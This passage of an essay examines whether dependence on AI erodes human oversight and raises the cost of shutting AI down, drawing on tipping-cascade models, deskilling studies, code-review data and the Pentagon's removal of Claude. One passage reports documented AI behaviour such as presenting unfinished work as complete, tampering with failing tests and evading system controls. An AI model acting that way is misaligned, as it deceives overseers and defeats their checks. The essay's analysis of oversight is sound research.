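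In *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements*, Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026) raise this objection to additive coupling, including its use in earlier work that Wunderling led. Their alternative gives each element two states, prosperous and degraded. In each time step, a prosperous element has a probability p of becoming degraded, and a degraded one has a probability q of recovering. If p and q stay constant, the long-run probability of being degraded is p/(p + q). This is 50% when p and q are both 1%, and 67% if a neighbour's collapse doubles p to 2%. In this model the factor acts on a probability, as it did in the questionnaire.

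Bara and colleagues also replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so an element becomes steadily more likely to tip as warming rises through the range of estimated thresholds. They estimate the risk to eight tipping elements and El Niño for each year until 2350 under different paths for greenhouse gas emissions, rather than counting cascades after everything has settled. The links between elements matter most after 2100, especially if emissions are high. Coral reefs will probably have collapsed by 2100 even on the path with the lowest emissions. Bara and colleagues recommend keeping warming as close as possible to 1.5 °C in the short term and below 1 °C in the longer run.

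The main finding of 2021 still holds under the new framework, where the links also make the climate less stable overall. This is some reassurance that the finding did not depend on adding pushes together, but the support is not fully independent because the new framework also relies on expert assessments of the links.

### Which cascades can be stopped, and which give warning?

The three patterns that Klose and colleagues distinguished in 2021 differ in how much time they leave to intervene. Holding the pressure on the first system steady can prevent the second from tipping in a two-phase cascade, but not in a domino or joint one. Klose and colleagues mention the Eocene–Oligocene transition, about 34 million years ago, as a possible two-phase cascade. The chemical record from that time changes in steps, which may mean that the Atlantic circulation tipped first and the Antarctic ice sheet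 followed as carbon dioxide slowly fell. Their model leaves out the fact that the same warming can push several climate systems at once.

Warnings of tipping usually rely on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. Researchers look for it in measurements over time, because slower recovery makes the values swing more widely (higher variance) and each value more like the one before it (higher autocorrelation).

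The lake equation shows how this can fail. A small disturbance to a lake resting at x dies away at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 for an undisturbed clear lake and 0 at the tipping point. The table shows two lakes joined by a one-way stream, with the link term ½·d·(x₁ + 1) and d = 0.2. The upstream farmers raise their load slowly from c₁ = 0, while the downstream load c₂ stays fixed.

| Moment | Upstream lake | Downstream, two-phase (c₂ = 0.16) | Downstream, domino (c₂ = 0.25) |
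|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Just before the upstream lake tips | 0 | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| After the upstream lake has tipped | murky | 0.27 | no clear state left |

In both cases, the upstream lake shows a clear warning before it tips. The downstream lake's recovery barely slows before then, because its own load has not changed and the upstream lake has changed only a little. In the two-phase case, the downstream lake's recovery slows sharply after the upstream lake tips and stays slow, so an observer has time to notice. In the domino case, the downstream lake is already turning murky by the time its recovery would have slowed.

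Klose and colleagues found the same failure in their simulations. They also found that the warning in a two-phase cascade is unreliable. The second system's recovery slows after the first one tips, whether or not the second then tips too, and no particular amount of slowing separates the two outcomes. They suggest combining these indicators with models of the underlying processes and direct monitoring. Their analysis assumes weak random disturbances and slowly rising pressure, so it probably understates how hard it is to get a reliable warning in a system that is changing fast.

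*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, the best-known warning of this kind, estimates with 95% confidence that the circulation will collapse between 2037 and 2109, assuming its simple model is roughly right. None of the large climate models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessed for its sixth report shows an abrupt collapse this century, though the panel has only medium confidence that one will not happen. Lam and Majszak say the panel lowered its confidence because of a study in which rapid changes in fresh water alone made the circulation collapse in an ocean model.

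The link from Greenland to the Atlantic overturning circulation, one of the three with the largest factor in the expert network, is also in doubt. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* reports that the meltwater has little effect on how abrupt or reversible future changes in the circulation would be. If Greenland can nevertheless tip the circulation in a domino cascade, steady measurements of the circulation would give little reassurance that it won't tip.

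### Objections to the idea of a tipping point

Klose and colleagues object that some researchers use "cascade" only when one tipping causes the next, while others use it for any series of abrupt changes. They say "tipping point" was used just as loosely before it. They keep the idea of a cascade and separate the three patterns to define it better.

Real systems may not have one sharp threshold. Wunderling and colleagues say in their 2021 paper that it remains open whether the whole Amazon forest has a single tipping point, since drought and fire may tip it region by region. The smooth curves that Bara and colleagues use are one way to address this. Tipping also need not be permanent. In Sinet and colleagues' runs with Greenland alone, the Atlantic circulation began to recover after about 3,000 years, as the meltwater declined, and was back at its old strength by about year 4,500, though that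 would be too late to help anyone living through the collapse. Lam and Majszak likewise note that tipping points need not involve abrupt or irreversible change.

To say which tipping points matter for policy, someone has to decide what time span counts and how much harm is significant. These are value judgments on which climate scientists have no special authority, so Lam and Majszak argue that these choices should be open to public debate.

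Another objection is that people who believe a climate deadline has passed may see no reason to keep trying. Critics use the term "deadline-ism" for treating climate change as a countdown to a fixed date, and Lam and Majszak mention it alongside "self-defeating alarmism". *Tipping points ahead?* notes, however, that scientists have presented the possibility of abrupt change as a decisive reason for swift action. Lam and Majszak want to avoid both alarmism and dismissal by being clear about what the expert judgements rest on.

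The deadline objection applies more strongly to AI, where the central term is "point of no return". A society that wrongly believed it had passed such a point might stop maintaining the skills and alternatives that would have let it recover.

### What climate science had to work with

Climate scientists understood much of the physics of individual tipping elements before they began to study how the elements affect each other. A 1961 model showed how the Atlantic circulation could have two stable states. The circulation carries salt north, where the salty water is dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the circulation going. Fresh water can weaken the circulation, which then carries less salt north and weakens further. Ice sheets have a similar feedback. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster.

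Researchers have also used ice cores to link abrupt warmings during the last ice age to large reorganisations of the Atlantic circulation, and other evidence suggests that Greenland was nearly free of ice during long warm periods in the past 2.6 million years. They now track ice loss from both ice sheets and estimate the strength of the circulation from sea temperatures. Cooling of 0.44 °C per century in part of the North Atlantic corresponds to a weakening of about 1.7 million cubic metres per second.

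Even so, Wunderling and colleagues found too little data on past interactions to work out the strength of the links, so they used the experts' factors. There is much less evidence to build on for the AI hypothesis. No established equation describes how a radiologist's skill fades, no society has a record of losing control over AI and regaining it, and dependence, oversight capacity and shutdown cost have no agreed units. Researchers could still survey AI experts, but they would first have to define the events. Kriegler and colleagues asked about a cut of at least 80% in the deep flow between Greenland and Scotland. For oversight, someone would have to choose an equivalent, such as a hospital in which fewer than one doctor in ten can still read a scan unaided.

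## Does dependence on AI reduce the capacity to oversee it?

Dependence could weaken oversight in two ways. People who let AI do a task may lose the skill to judge the result, or never gain it. AI may also produce more work than skilled people have time to check. The hypothetical hospital had both problems. It could free up time for checking within weeks by booking fewer scans, but rebuilding skill takes years.

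Researchers have mostly measured how much people use AI rather than how much they would lose without it, so their results only indirectly test how dependence affects oversight.

### Do people lose the skill to judge the work?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after the system arrived. In the three months before, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the same doctors found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Adjusted for patients'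 age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the system arrived (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

That is a large drop for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, so it is worth checking for other causes. The centres assigned AI by date within the second period, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remain even after the adjustment. In Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, she also notes that the study does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

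The missing inspection times matter because the doctors became much busier. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. That is 74% more in about the same time, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after AI arrived. A doctor in a hurry will find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill, so the Polish result may reflect the rise in volume as much as a loss of ability.

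Doctors in a Norwegian trial showed no lasting loss of skill at finding polyps after AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

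| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. They suggest the Polish loss may be temporary because, when their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

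Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI, which the table shows did not help them find more polyps. People who do not rely on a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by using it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and their first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The trial could also have missed a modest loss among the experienced doctors, since their results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

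A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this finding a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues warn that this study has the same problem, since doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

The evidence is stronger for people who have yet to learn a skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not direct answers, and some without AI. In an exam taken afterwards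 without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor version essentially removed the harm.

Both versions gave students AI help and differed mainly in whether students still had to work out the answers, so practice seems to matter more than the presence of AI. The students who used AI were also too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. This is a particular problem for oversight because people who overrate their understanding will not know when to ask for a second opinion.

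Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some software developers AI help while they learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI use impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and on average did not make them significantly faster. People need to be able to read and debug code to check what an AI has written.

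None of this shows that people forget what they already know. In mathematical models such as those of Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, and Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, skill decays when people delegate. Park and colleagues fit a forgetting rate to the 17% gap, but the Turkish students had probably never learned the material. If AI prevents skills from forming rather than eroding them, an institution's new recruits will lack those skills, while people who trained before AI can go on checking until they leave.

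### Does AI output outgrow the people who check it?

Software firms offer the clearest test of the volume route, because they record who checks what. A developer proposes a change to shared code in a pull request, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the product. If the change causes trouble later, someone can revert (undo) it.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

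The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The next table applies those shares to a firm that starts with 100 pull requests a month. Its counts are approximate because the published shares are rounded.

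| What happened to the pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody looked at grew about ninefold. The fall in the share that received comments is roughly what we would expect if each reviewer can properly examine only a fixed number a month. With 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many pull requests, that share would fall to 1.5/3.1, or 48%, of its old level, from 39% to 19%. He and colleagues observed 21%. They also found that the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

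On this account, oversight fell relative to output because attention is limited, even if no reviewer became less able. Until attention runs out, a firm with spare reviewers could take on more AI work without any loss of oversight. After that, the share of work that gets proper attention shrinks steadily as output grows, with no sharp threshold. The firm's starting slack therefore matters, as it did for the downstream lake.

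The causal evidence is stronger for output than for review. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI itself raised output 1.46-fold, less than the raw doubling. For review, they describe one company's history without estimating a causal effect. Part of the decline also came from management's decision to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

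### What do flat revert rates mean?

Less human review did not produce an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that were reverts fell slightly. AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be rejected. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature.

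The simplest explanation is that review still works. AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, or the new code may contain fewer faults. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. If 4% of changes contain a fault and people notice half of the faults, they revert 2% of changes. If the fault rate doubles to 8% and people notice only a quarter, they still revert 2%, but the share of changes that leave a fault in the product triples from 2% to 6%.

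He and colleagues name other weaknesses in these measures. Developers may use AI for safer changes, and slow-growing problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, take longer than two weeks to appear. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they cannot rule out hidden harm.

To tell the two explanations apart, a firm would have to measure how many faults its reviewers miss. It could plant known faults in a sample of changes and count how many get through. In the hospital, a manager could slip old scans with confirmed tumours into the daily queue. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, who want AI developers to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether their oversight catches the sabotage.

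### Is the software company typical?

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Multiplying those figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

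Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, because AI may write longer code that needs fewer remarks per line. Comments also declined on changes with no sign of AI use. Some of those changes probably involved undetected AI use, but reviewers with a lot of AI code to check may also have had less time for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues found that people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. For the 42 accounts that submitted pull requests in bulk with automation tools, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only projects active throughout.

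Some measures suggest that when people do review AI-written code, they review it at least as carefully as human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Similarly, He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of the same size by the same author.

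*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) sums up studies in which many AI-written changes received no human review and people often steered the AI system without inspecting its code. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, most changes made jointly by a person and an AI closed without explicit review. Joint changes from people who did not own the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for human-only changes. Newcomers using AI may therefore be getting less checking than core members, even though they know the project less well.

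Reviewers who approve work without reading it also lose practice, so a rising volume of work to review can eventually weaken their skills.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI could also strengthen oversight, in which case the effect of dependence on oversight would be stabilising. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If those reviews are any good, far more code gets some scrutiny than before, and the flat revert rate is consistent with that. This is the best 2026 field evidence in favour of AI checking AI, though it has the same weakness as the revert rate.

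Colonoscopy provides better evidence for a person and an AI checking together. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. The AI marks a spot and the doctor judges it. Confirming a problem is often much easier than finding it, which is also why AI critiques might help people review code or research. But a trial at Zhou's own hospital showed no gain, with doctors finding adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it.

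Handing review to AI can improve oversight even if no person reads the code. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of faults and AI reviewers catch 80%. If both review the code and their misses are unrelated, 8% of faults escape (0.4 × 0.2). If people then stop reviewing, 20% escape, which is still fewer than the 40% that escape when people work alone.

The advantage disappears if the AI that checks the code tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it. Suppose a quarter of the faults come from misunderstandings that the two systems share. If the reviewing AI misses all of these and catches 80% of the rest, 40% of the faults escape, as many as with human review alone. The remaining faults also cluster in one place, and people who no longer read the code are unlikely to discover where.

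Faults that look like success are especially hard to catch. Bodkin and colleagues list several that researchers have documented in AI systems, including presenting unfinished work as complete, tampering with failing tests and evading system controls. A checker that mostly looks at whether the tests pass would approve some of this work. Bodkin and colleagues add that scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, has made progress in limited scenarios, but that no leading AI company has a documented case of using its protocols in production.

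Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. They argue from the burden of proof and present no evidence that AI reviewers miss more than people do. The argument also supports a new kind of audit that they are proposing. It is still persuasive for AI companies, where a mistake in training can carry over into the next model and be expensive to remove.

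People inside those companies say that staff already read much less code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people there have to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first produced, although they were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task and a person supervises and approves it, which the person can do without understanding the result.

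Such remarks show that people in a position to know are worried, but not how common the problem is. If these people are right, the ability to monitor the most capable systems already depends partly on those systems. A company could then review more code than ever and still need an AI to judge whether the reviews are sound.

### Stabilising links that people could add

The tutor version in the Turkish trial is one example of a stabilising link, because it kept students practising. Comprehension audits, proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, are another. Independent auditors would pick pieces of an AI company's research and require the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that relied on it. The audits would therefore slow AI use whenever understanding fell too far.

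Random audits would quickly detect widespread ignorance. If the people responsible cannot explain 25% of projects, 17 audits have less than a 1% chance of missing the problem (0.75¹⁷). If only 5% of projects are affected, the same certainty requires 90 audits. Expecting an audit may also help, since a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. However, no company has tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that competition could lead companies to weaken them.

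### Which way does the arrow point?

Dependence on unrestricted AI reduces beginners' ability to oversee it, and two randomised trials support this. The effect can be close to zero if the tool makes them do the thinking. For experienced professionals, the direction of the effect is uncertain. The Polish study found a loss of ability that extra workload might explain, and the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss.

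In software, AI use has clearly reduced the share of work that people check, at least at one company and in many open-source projects. Whether total oversight has fallen depends on how good AI reviewers are, which the available measures do not show. At leading AI companies, dependence on AI has probably reduced human understanding, but the evidence is mostly staff remarks and figures the companies publish about themselves.

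These results do not carry over directly to institutions, because averages across individuals can overstate or understate the change in the institution as a whole. A hospital where most doctors lose skill can still check AI well if it keeps three excellent readers and gives them enough time. At the software company, by contrast, the typical reviewer commented as often as before, but the company checked a smaller share of its work.

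Loss of skill in individual doctors can also take years to affect a department's oversight. Suppose one of the hospital's ten doctors retires each year and each replacement reads scans 17% less well without AI, the figure from the student trial. After five years the department's average skill without AI would have fallen by only 8.5%, which few managers would notice. Oversight might remain adequate until the last of the older doctors leaves. None of the studies ran long enough to observe such a delayed drop. The Polish comparison covered about six months and the software data 28 months, both much shorter than a career.

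An institution can also respond in ways that a person in a trial cannot. The software company found more reviewers, but not enough, and used AI to cover the gap. Another firm might have limited how much AI code it accepted. Dependence tends to lower human oversight where managers let output grow faster than the time and practice people have for checking it. Competition makes managers more likely to allow this, but they can choose otherwise as long as the firm can afford to cut back on AI.

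## Does weaker oversight make AI more costly to shut down?

What a firm can afford depends on the cost of stopping its AI, which has four parts. In the hospital, where an update has made the AI system miss one type of small tumour, managers who think about switching it off would face all of them:

- Lost output is the 1,100 scans a day that nobody would read.
- Rebuilding time is how long the hospital needs to hire and train doctors, or to install another system.
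- Knock-on failures are breakdowns in other systems that use what the AI produces.
- Uncertainty is the cost of not knowing what the AI was doing, and therefore what will go wrong without it.

The cascade hypothesis needs weak oversight to raise this total beyond what dependence adds by itself.

### What oversight changes

Lost output and rebuilding time result directly from dependence. Even if managers understand their AI system perfectly, the hospital still has ten out-of-practice doctors to read 1,500 scans a day. If another vendor needs 30 working days to get its system running, the hospital falls 33,000 scans behind, however good its records are.

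Knock-on failures also require dependence, but oversight determines how many of them are unexpected. Suppose the hospital's scheduling software reads an urgency flag in each AI draft. When the AI stops, the flags go blank, the software treats a blank as "routine", and urgent patients drop to the back of the queue. A hospital that keeps a list of everything that uses the drafts can fix this in an afternoon, before it switches anything off, while one without a list finds out only after patients are affected.

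Uncertainty also makes a shutdown broader than it needs to be. Suppose the AI is faulty on only one type of scan, which makes up 100 of the daily 1,500. If the managers know which type it is, they can stop the AI for those scans alone. The doctors can then read the 100 scans unaided in a quarter of their day and check 1,125 of the AI's drafts in the rest. This leaves 275 scans undone, compared with 1,100 after a full shutdown. Managers who don't know which scans are affected can only leave the AI on for all of them or turn it off for all of them.

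The hospital must also find the patients it has already failed. If its records show that the update was installed 20 working days ago, the doctors have 2,000 old scans to reread, which takes them five days. If nobody recorded the date or the type of scan, they might have to reread a full year of scans. There are 375,000 of those, which would take about 940 working days, so in practice nobody would do it.

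The hospital has a duty to its patients to cover this second cost even if the system stays on, so strictly it is part of the wider cost of restoring control, not a shutdown cost. Managers may still treat it as a reason not to shut the system down, since doing so amounts to admitting the fault.

Not knowing what a system does can also be a reason to stop it. Suppose stopping the system would cost the hospital €10 million and the managers expect €8 million of harm if it keeps running, so they leave it on. If weak oversight adds €3 million to the cost of stopping but €6 million to the harm they expect, they will stop it. The hypothesis holds only if weak oversight raises the cost of stopping by more than it raises the expected harm. That could easily happen, because people who check less may also notice fewer faults. Managers who see few faults might expect only €2 million of harm, and would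 then leave the system on even if stopping it cost much less than €10 million.

### The arrows, including the return arrow

| Influence | How it works |
|---|---|
| More dependence raises shutdown cost | There is more output to lose and more to rebuild |
| More dependence lowers oversight capacity | Beginners don't learn the skill, and work outgrows its reviewers |
| Less oversight capacity raises shutdown cost | Knock-on failures come as a surprise, and shutdowns are blunt |
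| Higher shutdown cost raises dependence | Managers keep the system and build more on top of it |

Dependence and shutdown cost can reinforce each other in a short loop, close to the one Hendrycks and colleagues describe, without any loss of oversight. Weaker oversight adds to that loop, but it is not yet clear by how much.

Higher shutdown costs in turn increase dependence by leading managers to expect to keep a system. Managers who expect to keep it for ten years have little reason to pay for an alternative and good reason to buy whatever works with it. Each purchase can raise the cost of leaving by more than the one before. With four AI-run tasks, there are at most six pairs in which stopping one task could disrupt the other, and with eight tasks there are at most 28. Keeping tasks separate would reduce the number of such pairs.

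The return arrow can also be stabilising. A high shutdown cost that people notice early enough may frighten them into finding a second supplier.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Three times since 2023, users have lost an AI system that they were already using.

| What stopped | Began | How long | Who bore the cost | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | End of March 2023 | Four weeks | Italian users | Ways round the block |
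| Claude at the Pentagon | 27 February 2026 | 220 days to remove it | Military staff, contractors, Anthropic | OpenAI and xAI models, some work by hand |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 19 days | All its users | Older Claude models |

The Pentagon case is the most informative about established use. President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it", but the same post gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Fortune, 2026). Most other agencies had to stop immediately, according to PBS. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, said in a statement that it was taking Anthropic off its purchasing schedule. FedScoop found in the government's inventories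 that civilian agencies had used Claude for tasks such as analytical reports, coding and document summaries. Other models could probably take over most of these.

The military had gone further on 6 March, when the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

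All four parts of shutdown cost appeared within weeks. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted an official who described staff doing some of Claude's old tasks by hand in Excel. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model.

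The software company Palantir runs Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence. Developers had used Claude's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as swap the model. Developers elsewhere faced losing the AI agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

The Pentagon did not know how much its contractors relied on Anthropic and had to order them to find out. A government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain. They might not know, for instance, whether an open-source component came from the company.

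Removal took longer than the order allowed but less time than the contractor had feared. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that the transition was about 90% complete. On 5 October, more than five weeks after the six months ran out, the department declared that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Michael said that all of Maven's work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in it.

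Both the early warnings and the later reassurance came from people with a stake in the change. In March, staff and contractors who preferred Claude called its removal wasteful and its rivals worse. By September, Michael, who had to defend the change, said that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. The dates, which are harder to dispute, suggest that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in about seven months if its leaders insist and rival models are nearly as good.

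The delay is weak evidence that weaker oversight makes AI more costly to shut down. The war with Iran began the day after the order. Some staff stalled, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle. None of this depended on whether anyone understood what Claude was doing. The search for hidden uses comes closest to an oversight problem, but it concerned where the model was, which a department could know without being able to judge the model's answers.

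Comparisons between organisations also point to dependence. KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, expected "minimal impacts" because it relied on no single supplier of language models for any of its work. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten defence start-ups in one investor's portfolio had backed off using Claude for defence work within days and were already replacing it. These firms had alternatives or had built less on their AI systems. They may also have understood those systems better than the Pentagon did, but the reports contain no evidence of this.

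### What the ban did to dependence

The behavior of Pentagon staff shows how weaker oversight can make AI harder to shut down. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some people were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows. Each new workflow would have made removal harder. Someone familiar with the matter told the BBC that employees used Claude tools throughout the dispute, including the more powerful Mythos models. Anthropic published its safety report on the first Mythos model in April, so some staff had started using a new Anthropic model after the order to stop using the old ones.

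Their superiors instead turned to other suppliers. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The high cost of leaving ended up having a stabilising effect, because it led the Pentagon to reduce its dependence on a single supplier, but only after an outside event had exposed that cost.

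Dependence on AI in general probably grew. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Another, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. If that gap is close to typical, the military will have much more to lose from a shutdown once its own tools are as good.

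The Pentagon therefore measured the cost of changing suppliers, which is lower than the cost of doing without AI. If only one company's model turns out to be unsafe, switching to a safe rival is enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to a permanent loss of power, since people may still have options for replacing the AI. But if every leading model shared the same fault, or the same attack disabled them all, the Pentagon's new contracts would not help much.

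Anthropic has also lost business, worth billions of dollars by its own estimate, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. It was still able to list its shares on Nasdaq in November. In late September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models also face legal risk and disruption as long as the ruling stands. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

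In that ruling, uncertainty counted against an AI system. The Pentagon argued for removing the model partly because it was unsure what a supplier might do to it, and the judges gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send out updates that changed it.

### Two quicker withdrawals

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried the model about once a minute that evening, logged the cut-off at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's other models kept working, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*. Few people can have built much on Fable 5 in three days.

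Fable 5 went offline within hours, while removing Claude from the Pentagon took seven months. The hypothesis predicts such a gap, but the two cases differ in more than dependence. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on its own service and could cut it off centrally, while the Pentagon had to replace software inside classified networks and get the replacements certified.

The suspension also gives a little evidence about how uncertainty affects shutdowns. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Hospital managers who couldn't tell which scans were faulty would likewise have to make a complete stop instead of a partial one. But Anthropic lacked knowledge about its users, and dependence on AI had not caused that gap.

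Users still faced disruption after the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a stricter filter to block the method the Amazon researchers had found, and the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Italy's block on ChatGPT is the only one of the three withdrawals with a published estimate of lost output. The country's data protection authority acted over privacy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. A later analysis by the same economists, with a larger sample, found that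 less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

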